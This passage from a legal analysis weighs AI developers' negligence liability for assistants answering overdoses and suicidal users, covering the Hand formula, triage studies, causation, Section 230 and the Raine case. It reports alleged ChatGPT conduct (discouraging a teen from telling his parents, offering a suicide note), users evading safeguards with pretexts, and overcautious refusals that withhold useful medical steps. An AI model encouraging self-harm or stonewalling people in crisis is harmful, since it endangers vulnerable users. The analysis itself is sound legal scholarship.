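The company can reply that the pharmacist in *Hooks* controlled the supply of the drug, whereas an assistant only provides information. Pharmacists also have a licence and professional training, which is partly why customers trust them, and many states still give them only a limited duty to warn. These are good reasons not to hold every assistant to a pharmacist's standard in every conversation, but they are less convincing when the assistant recommends a dose to a particular person. The comparison with pharmacists is of little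 use when a user reports chest pain or suicidal thoughts.

### What other companies do

A well-known American decision prevents an industry from setting its own standard of care. A company therefore cannot settle the question by arguing, as companies often will, that its assistant is as careful as its competitors'. The argument still has some merit, because developers know better than judges what is technically feasible.

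In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) considered two tugs that lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts would have persuaded their captains to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Although only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios at the time, Hand held the tugs liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but pointed out that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

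The decision gives claimants a reason to compare assistants. If one developer's model reliably takes a useful step in an emergency and most others don't, the other developers can't defend themselves by saying that most of the industry does the same as they do. The claimant should also show that the step cost little and worked reliably, as radios did by 1932. The comparison must be with what was available at the time, because a model's good performance in 2026 doesn't show what a careful company could have built in 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

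### The Hand formula

Learned Hand, the same judge, later wrote the best-known account of how to decide whether a precaution is worth taking, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944 after men from a tug adjusted its ropes. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak. The tug companies argued that the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

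Hand reasoned that this depended on the probability of the barge breaking away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if

B < P × L

The result depends on the circumstances. The danger was greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so he had to be able to go ashore sometimes. Hand held only that someone should have been aboard during daylight working hours.

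In the student's case, the danger is already present because the student has reported an overdose. The possible loss is liver failure or death, and the precaution is to train the assistant to respond with "call poison control now". The furniture shop also had a precaution available. Before launch, an employee could have tested its customer-service bot with a suicidal message in less than a minute.

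The formula is mainly a way to organise an argument. Judges usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonable person would have done rather than apply the formula, and privacy and a user's trust are hard to value in money. But the formula is useful when a precaution affects many people who are in no danger.

### False alarms

A company that wants to help people at risk of suicide must first find them. With 1.2 million people at risk among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the imaginary detector from earlier would produce about 1.08 million correct flags a week and, because it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, about 7.99 million false ones. The share of flags that are right is therefore

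1.08 ÷ (1.08 + 7.99) = 11.9%

or about one in eight.

Suppose the company must choose between showing every flagged user a helpline message and calling the police about every flagged user. Hand's formula compares the burden of each response with the loss it is expected to prevent. Every input in this table except the 11.9% is an illustrative assumption.

| For each flag | Helpline message | Police call |
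|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting, including annoyance or distress (B) | $1 | $500 |
| Chance that the flag is right | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Chance that acting on a correct flag prevents a death | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Loss if the person dies (L) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss prevented (P × L) | about $12 | about $119 |
| Is B less than P × L? | Yes | No |

The chance of preventing a death is low because a correct flag means only that the person shows signs of suicidal planning, and most such people will not die that week. Even with the table's assumption that a police call is ten times as likely as a message to save someone, the call fails the test by a wide margin.

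The result for the message depends little on the assumptions. At a cost of $1, the message would pass even if it saved only one in 1.19 million of the people correctly flagged, or slightly fewer than one person a week. It would fail if it did no good, or if it put as many people off seeking help as it persuaded. That is a real possibility, since neither survey of people who had used chatbots for support found that referrals led them to contact a helpline or a professional.

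The police call would pass if at least half the flags were right. To achieve that without missing more people, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 740 of everyone else, instead of one in 100. Even then the company would make over two million calls a week, far more than the police could answer properly. Police visits can also lead to deaths. On the table's assumptions, calling the police about every flag would save 108 lives a week and produce about nine million visits. If more than one visit in 84,000 led to a death, the policy would kill more people than it saved.

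Human review would improve the accuracy, but at five minutes per flagged conversation, the company would have to pay about 19,000 full-time reviewers. A reasonable company would probably send the message widely and have people review only the most alarming conversations. If a reviewer read that a user had taken an overdose and was losing consciousness at a known address, the probability of death would be far higher than in the table, and a call to the emergency services would easily be justified.

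### How current assistants behave

In 2016, Adam Miner and colleagues tested the smartphone voice assistants Siri, Google Now, Cortana and S Voice. Siri and Google Now referred people who mentioned suicide to a helpline, but only Siri directed someone reporting a heart attack to the emergency services. Companies have therefore had about ten years' notice that people might turn to an assistant in an emergency.

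Today's assistants are much better at recognising an emergency when a user describes it fully. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 psychiatric cases, each with all the relevant facts in the message, and asked how soon the person needed to be seen. The chatbots recommended immediate assessment in all but 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), and assessment within 24 to 48 hours in those 23. Exaggerating the urgency of milder cases accounted for 97% of their errors.

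The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to overstate the urgency of more of the other cases. So a company doesn't meet the standard of reasonable care just by telling its assistant to be more cautious, because some users will make needless trips to hospital and may stop trusting the advice.

A much smaller study, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the NHS's online symptom checker. Both assistants sent all five emergency cases to hospital, while the symptom checker recommended a call with a nurse for one of them, a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure. Five cases are too few to rank them, but a court would find this kind of comparison useful because people who don't ask an assistant may well use the symptom checker.

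ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI does offer for health questions, did worse. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases. That figure comes from only four case descriptions covering two conditions, and most of the errors involved one of them, asthma. The product recognised every stroke and severe allergic reaction. The results for its crisis banner are more troubling. When a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses, but when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case, it appeared in none. A company would find it hard to explain why those results should stop a suicide safeguard from appearing.

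People also tend to reveal a problem gradually while asking about something else. Peart and colleagues studied this with three community mental health support workers. They wrote an ordinary conversation in which a user sends 21 messages about things like cooking and replying to a friend, then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". No sign amounted to a crisis by itself. One version had all five in the last message, and the other spread them across the conversation.

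Two of the support workers decided how an assistant should respond in each of nine scenarios. The responses ranged from gently suggesting help to putting the user's task aside. Where the two disagreed, the researchers used the less demanding answer. They ran more than 7,400 conversations, and the table gives the share of final replies that met the standard.

| Model | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
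|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

When the signs were spread out, GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of help in 71% of conversations, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. Grok 4.3 did not acknowledge the distress in 57% of conversations.

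A claimant could use these results as Hand used the radios, since one developer's models did far better than the others. The company's best reply is that the researchers tested the models through a developer interface, without the instructions and safety software that consumer products add. It could also point out that professionals miss such signs. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. A court should therefore be slow to treat a failure to predict suicide as carelessness, but an assistant can acknowledge that someone is struggling without predicting what they will do.

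*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on more explicit crises, using 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages, listed criteria for a good reply and weighted each one. The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%.

The models rarely wrote anything harmful. More often, they recognised the crisis but left out a useful step, such as pointing to the right crisis service. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it omitted at least one such step in 35.3% of conversations, though it usually offered some other route to human help. The median model met 46.0% of the criteria for calming the situation, and the best met 74.6%.

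Rein and colleagues conclude that better behaviour is achievable, since a deployed model already achieves it, but they cannot explain why other models don't. They also found only weak evidence that their scores match clinicians' overall judgements of whether a reply was adequate. A low score is therefore a reason to question a company about its testing, but does not by itself prove a breach.

Testing a model without users may not be enough. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a trial in which language models identified 94.9% of medical conditions by themselves, yet people who consulted them did no better than people who didn't. A careful company would therefore also test what ordinary people understand from the answers and what they do next.

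### What assistants leave out

To measure the harm assistants do by withholding information, Gringras wrote 60 medical scenarios in which good advice conflicts with the caution that safety training tends to produce, and collected 3,600 responses from six models. The scoring separated harm caused by dangerous statements from harm caused by omissions. In each of 22 pairs of scenarios, he presented the same problem once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's.

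In one pair, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years and has ten days of pills left. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and the next appointment is six weeks away. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five graded responses, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but it did warn against stopping suddenly, list danger signs and suggest ways to get a short-term prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same problem, the model provided a schedule every time.

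Omission harm, scored from 0 to 4, averaged 0.38 points higher when a patient asked than when a doctor did. Of the important steps that might conflict with safety training, the models took 82.0% when a doctor asked and 68.9% when a patient asked. Other important steps showed almost no difference, which suggests the models were not simply less helpful to patients in general.

Some of these numbers depend heavily on who did the scoring. They come from 785 responses, most of them from an earlier pilot run, that Claude Opus 4.6 graded. It also graded its own responses and gave itself a gap of 0.65, while an independent AI judge put its gap at 0.06 and the average gap at 0.22. Gringras had also predicted that models with more safety training would withhold more from patients, but the data did not support this. He chose scenarios that had made at least four models cautious in earlier trials, so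 the results do not show how often withholding happens in ordinary use.

The judges' disagreement also matters for the law. The independent judge found no omission harm in 86.6% of the responses that Opus had marked as harmful omissions. It used scoring rules that counted a reply as largely adequate if it gave the user at least one workable next step, such as going to an emergency department. Two physicians who used the same rules mostly agreed with it. The reply about alprazolam was probably good enough if reasonable care means giving the user a workable next step, but it was inadequate if reasonable care means giving everything a good doctor would want to know.

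A workable next step seems the better minimum for a layperson. The psychiatrist could monitor the patient for seizures, and even Gringras's model answer treats ten days as too short to come off the drug safely. The step must be one this user can take, so telling the patient only to ask the family doctor, who had already refused, would not be enough.

### Whether refusing is the careful choice

Kaveladze and colleagues argue that some companies design refusals and standard helpline referrals mainly to limit their own liability, and that these responses can hurt users who have nobody else to ask. A teenager who mentions their distress for the first time and gets a stock message may feel dismissed and not bring it up again.

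Gringras compares this behaviour to defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests because they are more likely to be sued over a missed diagnosis than a wasted test. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties, 93% admitted to practising it. A developer has a similar incentive if it measures the harm from its assistant's answers but not from its refusals. Under Hand's formula, that developer has miscalculated, because the harm from refusing counts too.

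A refusal may also mislead the user into concluding that there is nothing urgent to know. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a user who receives a generic refusal can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, whether it had learned to withhold it, or whether a filter removed its answer.

The case for engaging also has weaknesses. It relies more on argument than measurement, and nobody seems to have established what people do after an assistant refuses to help them in an emergency. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, most published recommendations oppose using AI as a crisis resource, and the American Psychological Association has called general-purpose chatbots "unpredictable" in crisis management. They add that no evaluation has been shown to predict what happens to high-risk users. A model that scores well in a test might still do harm over months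 of conversation, which several families allege happened with ChatGPT. A company could reasonably prefer a short referral if it has good evidence that its assistant becomes less reliable as such conversations continue.

But an assistant that declines to tell the student whether the dose is safe can still say that treatment may be urgent, provide the number for poison control and help the student prepare to call. Kaveladze and colleagues similarly suggest that an assistant could help a frightened user practise a call to a crisis line. A sensible layperson, a trained helper and a pharmacist would all do something like this for the student, rather than only say that they can't discuss medication.

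## Prove the cause and answer the defences

Once the student has proved that a careful company would have trained its assistant to reply "call poison control now", the company will argue that this reply would have changed nothing. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) expects causation, which depends heavily on the facts of each case, to decide the pending negligence and wrongful death claims. A company that loses that argument can still blame the user for part of the harm, or claim that a federal statute or the Constitution protects it.

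### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

The usual test for factual cause is whether the harm would have happened but for the breach. The court compares what happened with what would have happened if the company had taken care and the assistant had answered carefully, rather than if there had been no assistant. If the student wrote "ok, going to bed then" while treatment would still have worked, the chat log is good evidence that a better answer would have helped.

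In California, the jury decides whether the breach was a substantial factor in causing the harm. This normally requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach, but the breach need not be the only cause or the main one.

Sometimes a late answer only reduces the user's chance of recovery. If prompt treatment would have saved the student's liver in 40% of such cases, the student loses the claim, because treatment would more likely than not have failed. In *Hotson v. East Berkshire* (1987), an English hospital missed a boy's hip injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75% chance that his disability would have developed anyway, and the House of Lords refused to award him a quarter of the damages for the lost 25% chance. Massachusetts compensates patients for lost chances, but only in claims over medical care, and California's appeal courts have refused to do so.

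Suicide is harder because it usually has several causes and no medical test separates them. Statistics help only if the effect is large. If people exposed to a hazard die R times as often as similar people who were not exposed, the chance that the hazard caused a particular death among them is roughly

(R − 1) ÷ R

If a hazard raises the risk of harm by half, the chance that it caused a particular case is 33%. That chance exceeds 50% only if the hazard more than doubles the risk. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about a morning sickness drug, a federal appeal court applying California law required claimants who relied on statistics alone to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. Nobody seems to have measured how much assistants raise the risk, so families have to rely on what the conversations show about one person.

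They also have to choose carefully what they say the assistant should have done instead. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, Adam Raine's parents point out that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to refuse some copyright requests and could shut down dangerous chats. That is evidence that OpenAI could have ended Adam's conversations, but not that ending them would have saved him, since he might have opened another chatbot or stopped telling anyone. The allegation that ChatGPT talked him out of leaving a sign for his family is easier to connect with his death, because his parents might have found out if he had left one.

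### When suicide or a crime breaks the chain

A factual cause may still be too remote to create legal liability, and American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Co.* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railway was not liable for his death.

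*Tate v. Canonica* (1960) recognized two exceptions in California. A careless defendant can be liable for causing a mental illness that gave the person an uncontrollable impulse to die by suicide. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the family need not prove such an impulse. The carelessness exception might apply to someone whose delusions an assistant made worse. It fits Adam's case less well, because OpenAI can argue that he thought about suicide for months and made a choice.

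Another exception covers defendants whose duty was to prevent the suicide, such as hospitals and jailers. In *Reeves v. Commissioner of Police* (2000), London police failed to protect a prisoner they knew to be a suicide risk. The House of Lords held that his suicide could not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to guard against it. English law also goes further than *Scheffer* for people outside custody. In *Corr v. IBC Vehicles* (2008), a machine injured a factory worker, who became depressed and killed himself almost six years later. The Lords held his employer liable for the death.

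The reasoning in *Reeves* resembles section 449 of the Second Restatement. If the likelihood that someone will act in a certain way makes the defendant's conduct careless, that act does not relieve the defendant of liability. This is probably the Raines' best argument. Suicide was an unexpected result of a train collision, but it is the main danger when an assistant encourages a suicidal boy. OpenAI would reply that section 449 mostly concerns other people's acts and that *Tate* sets the rule for suicide in California.

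None of this weakens the claim of the student who took too many tablets by accident, because going to bed was a foreseeable response to the assistant's answer.

The same principle applies to crime. A gunman's decision to shoot people normally breaks the chain of causation, unless the company's conduct was careless because of the danger of such an attack. One set of conversations can raise questions about both a killing and a suicide, and a jury could find that it contributed to only one of them. This could happen in the two suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. According to the Daily Journal (2026), the state case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case on whether it contributed to his suicide.

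### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

In November 2025, OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint by denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI first argued that Adam had told ChatGPT about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that dated back several years before he used it.

Evidence that Adam Raine was already at risk does little for OpenAI unless it shows that he would have died anyway. A defendant has to take an injured person as it finds them, and someone already at risk is easier to harm. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that ChatGPT had counselled Adam against telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. If that's true, the advice was more dangerous because he was already at risk.

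OpenAI's second point was that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. If he read those messages and rejected them all, a jury may doubt that one more would have saved him. But that count doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote next. The family accepts that ChatGPT gave him a helpline number, but alleges that he easily got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions. The referrals also suggest that ChatGPT detected the danger each time, which may help the family prove breach.

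OpenAI also blamed other people for failing to respond to Adam's distress. He had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and they ignored him. This could weaken the complaint's claim, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2025), that ChatGPT was "drawing him away from his real-life support system". But other people's failure to rescue someone doesn't normally excuse whoever put that person in danger. Edelson replied that OpenAI had no explanation for Adam's last hours, when ChatGPT allegedly gave him a pep talk and offered to write a suicide note.

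The full transcripts should settle some of this. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, which needed more context. It filed the transcripts under seal and added in December that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

### The terms of use as a defence

OpenAI's remaining argument relied on its terms of use. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that these forbid anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone to use it for suicide or self-harm or to bypass its safeguards. Users also acknowledge that they use it at their "sole risk" and agree not to rely on it as their only source of facts.

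Breaking the company's usage rules gives it a reason to close a user's account, but does not by itself cancel a duty of care. A rule against discussing suicide is an odd defence to a claim that the company handled suicidal users badly, because someone in a crisis can break the rule simply by how they word a request for help.

The rule against bypassing safeguards is more useful to OpenAI, because a user who lies to get an answer has contributed to the resulting harm. But a jury that believes OpenAI told the model to assume users meant well may conclude that OpenAI left its safeguard easy to bypass.

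California law limits the sole-risk clause in several ways. A company cannot use a contract to avoid liability for gross negligence, as the state's Supreme Court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) after a girl drowned at a summer camp. A manufacturer also cannot disclaim strict liability to an injured consumer. A minor can usually cancel a contract, as can the minor's heirs or estate if the minor dies. The clause is a greater threat to an adult with an ordinary negligence claim, such as Scott Winters. The promise not to rely on ChatGPT alone also fits his case better than the Raines', since he complains of bad information while they complain mainly of encouragement.

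### Dividing the fault

A user's carelessness usually reduces compensation instead of ending the claim. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the judge calculates the damages. California has divided damages this way since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), and extended the rule to strict product liability three years later. Other states award nothing to a claimant whose share of the fault is above a set limit, and a few, such as Alabama, still award a careless claimant no damages for negligence.

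If the student's losses were $1 million, the student would recover these amounts for negligence:

| Student's share of fault | California | Florida (no recovery above 50%) | Georgia (no recovery at 50% or more) | Alabama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A California jury would compare Adam with a reasonably careful person of his age and experience, not with an adult. Even when the defendant is liable, it is hard to decide how much fault to assign to someone who died by suicide. In *Reeves* the Lords halved the damages, but in *Corr*, where the employer's carelessness had caused the depression, they made no reduction.

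The division of fault between companies also affects how much each may have to pay. Suppose the family of the furniture shop's customer proves negligence, and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the shop. In California, the family could collect all the funeral costs and lost income from the shop alone, but only 30% of the damages for the loss of the customer's companionship.

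### How mock jurors blame an AI system

Jurors cannot assign a percentage of fault to the assistant, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign its share of the blame. They recruited 199 US participants online and gave each two of four written scenarios: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself, then divided it again after learning that the system could not bear any.

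About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one scenario. They then had to reassign the AI's share of the blame. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), they gave some of that share to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it to the company. Scaling up the remaining shares explains part of this, since it raises everyone's. But in 27% of cases the victim or the user received more than scaling would explain. One participant who had given the company 40% of the fault and the AI 15% cut the company's share to 30% when the AI could no longer be blamed.

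In the last stage, the researchers explained how the fault percentages would determine compensation and let participants revise them. Some participants learned of rules under which a small change in fault could wipe out or restore the victim's compensation. Only 10 of 258 judgements crossed such a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. However, one participant lowered a victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49% while giving the same reasons as before. So a claimant in Georgia shouldn't count on jurors to adjust their findings out of sympathy.

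The weight-loss scenario is the closest to a medical emergency. A man with earlier kidney problems followed a plan that a friend had obtained from an AI system, despite its advice to see a doctor. Participants assigned him 64% of the fault on average, more than the 50% the researchers had intended. This result is encouraging for companies whose assistants recommend a doctor, but the researchers wrote the scenario so that the company did not contribute to the harm.

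Real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. None of the scenarios was about suicide, and the victim and the user were different people. The student is both, so blame shifted to either role would reduce the student's compensation. Nguyen and colleagues propose that careless deployers and users should each be liable for a victim's full compensation, but this would not help someone harmed by their own conversation with an assistant.

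### Section 230

OpenAI also argues that a federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, bars the Raines' claims. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a Facebook user posts a dangerous claim about pills, an injured reader can generally sue the user but not Meta. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

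That definition is a problem for AI companies, because no third party wrote the sentence telling the student that the dose was harmless. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, has said that it will not be a defence for content ChatGPT creates, according to Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that the statute does not apply in *Raine* because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output.

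A company could argue that its model only remixes other people's writing from its training data. A Daily Journal article on chatbot defamation rejects this argument because people value these systems for producing fresh content. The argument is stronger when an assistant copies a passage from a website and cites the source. The company could also argue that the user helped create the answer. Reason cites Goldman's suggestion that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators. It also quotes Jess Miers, a law professor, who finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately circumvents reasonable safeguards. That might help OpenAI in Adam's case, since he used pretexts, but not in the case of the student, who asked a sincere question.

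The most useful ruling so far, *Bouck v. Meta*, is about advertising. Investors lost money after seeing Facebook and Instagram ads for a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that scammers had used Meta's AI tools, which generated additional text and images from an advertiser's message. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that Meta's tools would not have produced the words without the scammers' inspiration, but held that Meta still created them.

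On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a related case brought by people whose endorsements scammers had faked in investment ads. They complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, as Goldman explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. The difference helps the student, because the assistant supplied the false statement itself, whereas Meta's tool embellished a lie that somebody else had started.

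Seeborg also rejected the argument that Meta could not have known the ads were suspicious because software had reviewed them. He reasoned that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not rely on that choice to claim ignorance. This resembles Wills's proposal about what a company knows through its models. Goldman finds the judge's treatment superficial. The criticism has some merit, because so much screening now happens without people that courts need a fuller answer to when a machine's detection counts as a company's knowledge.

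*Bouck* does not bind the California state judges hearing most of the ChatGPT cases, but Seeborg's view is not unusual. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the statute at the dismissal stage when claimants allege that AI tools contributed materially to unlawful content. A Munich court has reached a similar conclusion under German law. According to Techdirt, it found that Google's AI search summaries were Google's own content and temporarily barred the company from repeating false claims about two publishers in them.

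Section 230 may also become less useful for ending cases early. In August 2026, the federal appeal court for California and other western states held in a social media case that the statute is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that fails to get a suit dismissed may therefore have to fight it to the end before it can appeal. Mike Masnick objects on Techdirt that the law was meant to end bad cases early.

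### The First Amendment

In *Garcia*, the makers of Character.AI relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. They argued that a chatbot's output is speech and that the First Amendment protects even speech that allegedly leads to suicide. Judge Anne Conway was not persuaded and, according to Futurism, wrote that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

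Conway left open whether chatbot output can be speech. She was not prepared to decide that it was at such an early stage, and she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive information. The case settled before anyone offered her a better explanation of why the output is speech. OpenAI could offer one by adopting Goldman's comparison with publishers. But the more it claims ChatGPT's answers as its own expression, the harder it becomes to argue under Section 230 that somebody else provided them.

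Even if an assistant's output is speech, people can be liable for physical harm their speech causes. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court held the station liable and rejected its First Amendment defence. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), by contrast, a state appeal court dismissed a suit over the suicide of a 19-year-old who had been listening to Ozzy Osbourne. Osbourne's songs addressed the public at large and did not urge anyone to act immediately.

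An assistant's answer to a particular user looks more like the station's invitation than like a song, especially when the user has just described an immediate danger. The company has a better First Amendment argument when a user asks for a poem about death or an essay on the ethics of suicide.

The distinction between encouraging suicide and assisting it may also matter. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a former nurse had urged people online to kill themselves. Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the parts of a criminal law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it. If a California court took the same approach to civil claims, the Raines would be safer relying on the information ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam than on its alleged encouragement.

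### The claim that the AI acted by itself

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. This removes the defence that nobody at the company chose the harmful words and that the model's unpredictable behaviour broke the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the injury.

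AB 316 still lets companies present evidence about causation and foreseeability, raise other defences and blame other people. OpenAI can't defeat the student's claim by saying that ChatGPT chose the answer on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the fault. The claimant must still prove a duty and a breach, or a defect. The parties may also dispute whether AB 316 applies to a death in 2025, such as Adam's, because new California statutes do not usually change the consequences of past conduct.

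The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about computer hacking in a 2026 decision that Techdirt describes. It held that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, a person, not the agent, is accessing it under the federal hacking law. It is harder to decide which person, though this is easier in an ordinary chat with ChatGPT, where the developer is also the deployer.

### Cases that survive and then fail

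A refusal to dismiss lets a case proceed without deciding liability, though these rulings are commonly misread as findings of liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, for example, a Georgia radio host sued after ChatGPT produced a false suggestion that he had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, and Brown and Hummel (2024), in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, warned companies that such errors might make them liable.

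OpenAI won the defamation case in May 2025, before trial. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court held that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken its output as fact, and that OpenAI's extensive work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. The first point should not worry the student too much, because defamation depends on whether a reader would take a statement as fact, and a general warning about errors may not be enough when the assistant gives a specific answer about an overdose. The second point could help any company with good testing records.

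*Bouck* did not last long either. Seeborg dismissed it in June 2026 because the investors' account of Meta's role made their claim one of securities fraud, which federal law barred them from bringing under state law. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) had already pointed out that his March ruling made no findings of fact.

Headlines make it easier to read too much into early rulings. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that the federal suit over Soelberg's suicide could continue, but Seeborg had decided only whether it should wait for the state case. In July, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's claim that Google's chatbot had defamed him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes the judge describing "a new frontier for defamation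 law", but she decided the motion on ordinary precedents and left the novel questions for later.

*Garcia* concerned a companion chatbot. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protects a general-purpose assistant's answer in an emergency, or to have applied AB 316 to such an answer. In the coordinated California proceeding, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the claimants' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

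## Compare the company's promises with the product

Suppose the student's negligence claim fails because treatment would have come too late whatever the assistant wrote. A state could still sue the company under consumer protection law if the company had advertised its assistant as reliable on health. The state would have to prove that the advertising was likely to mislead people, but not that it misled this student or damaged the student's liver.

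In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against the company for marketing that played down the risks of surgical mesh. The state didn't have to prove that the marketing had injured any particular patient. A case about an AI company's safety claims might not need that proof either, which would help when a suicide has several possible causes and nobody can say what would have prevented it.

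### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive or unfair business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC looks at the overall impression, so an advertisement can deceive people without containing a false sentence. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and it presumes that claims about safety are material.

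A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. So a company that promises safe answers about overdoses can face FTC action merely because it never tested whether the answers were safe.

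A practice can be unfair under the FTC Act regardless of what the company said. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test also requires causation, but it is enough that the practice tends to injure consumers, even if it can't be shown to have caused a particular death.

Most states have similar laws. Florida's test for deception is close to the federal one, but its courts also use an older definition of unfairness that gives judges much more discretion. It covers conduct that offends public policy and is, for example, "unethical" or "substantially injurious to consumers".

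The FTC can order a company to stop a practice, but its power to obtain money is limited. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the agency could not use its usual route to court to obtain refunds. It can still seek refunds by a slower route in some cases, and it can seek penalties if a company breaks an existing order or certain rules. States can often seek penalties for a first violation, which is one reason their suits matter.

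### Florida's suit

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts. Four rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and one of those uses a standard from federal rules on children's privacy. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (conduct that harms the community's health or safety).

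Much of the complaint compares what OpenAI and Altman said with what the state alleges they did.

| Statement | Conduct the state alleges | Likely reply |
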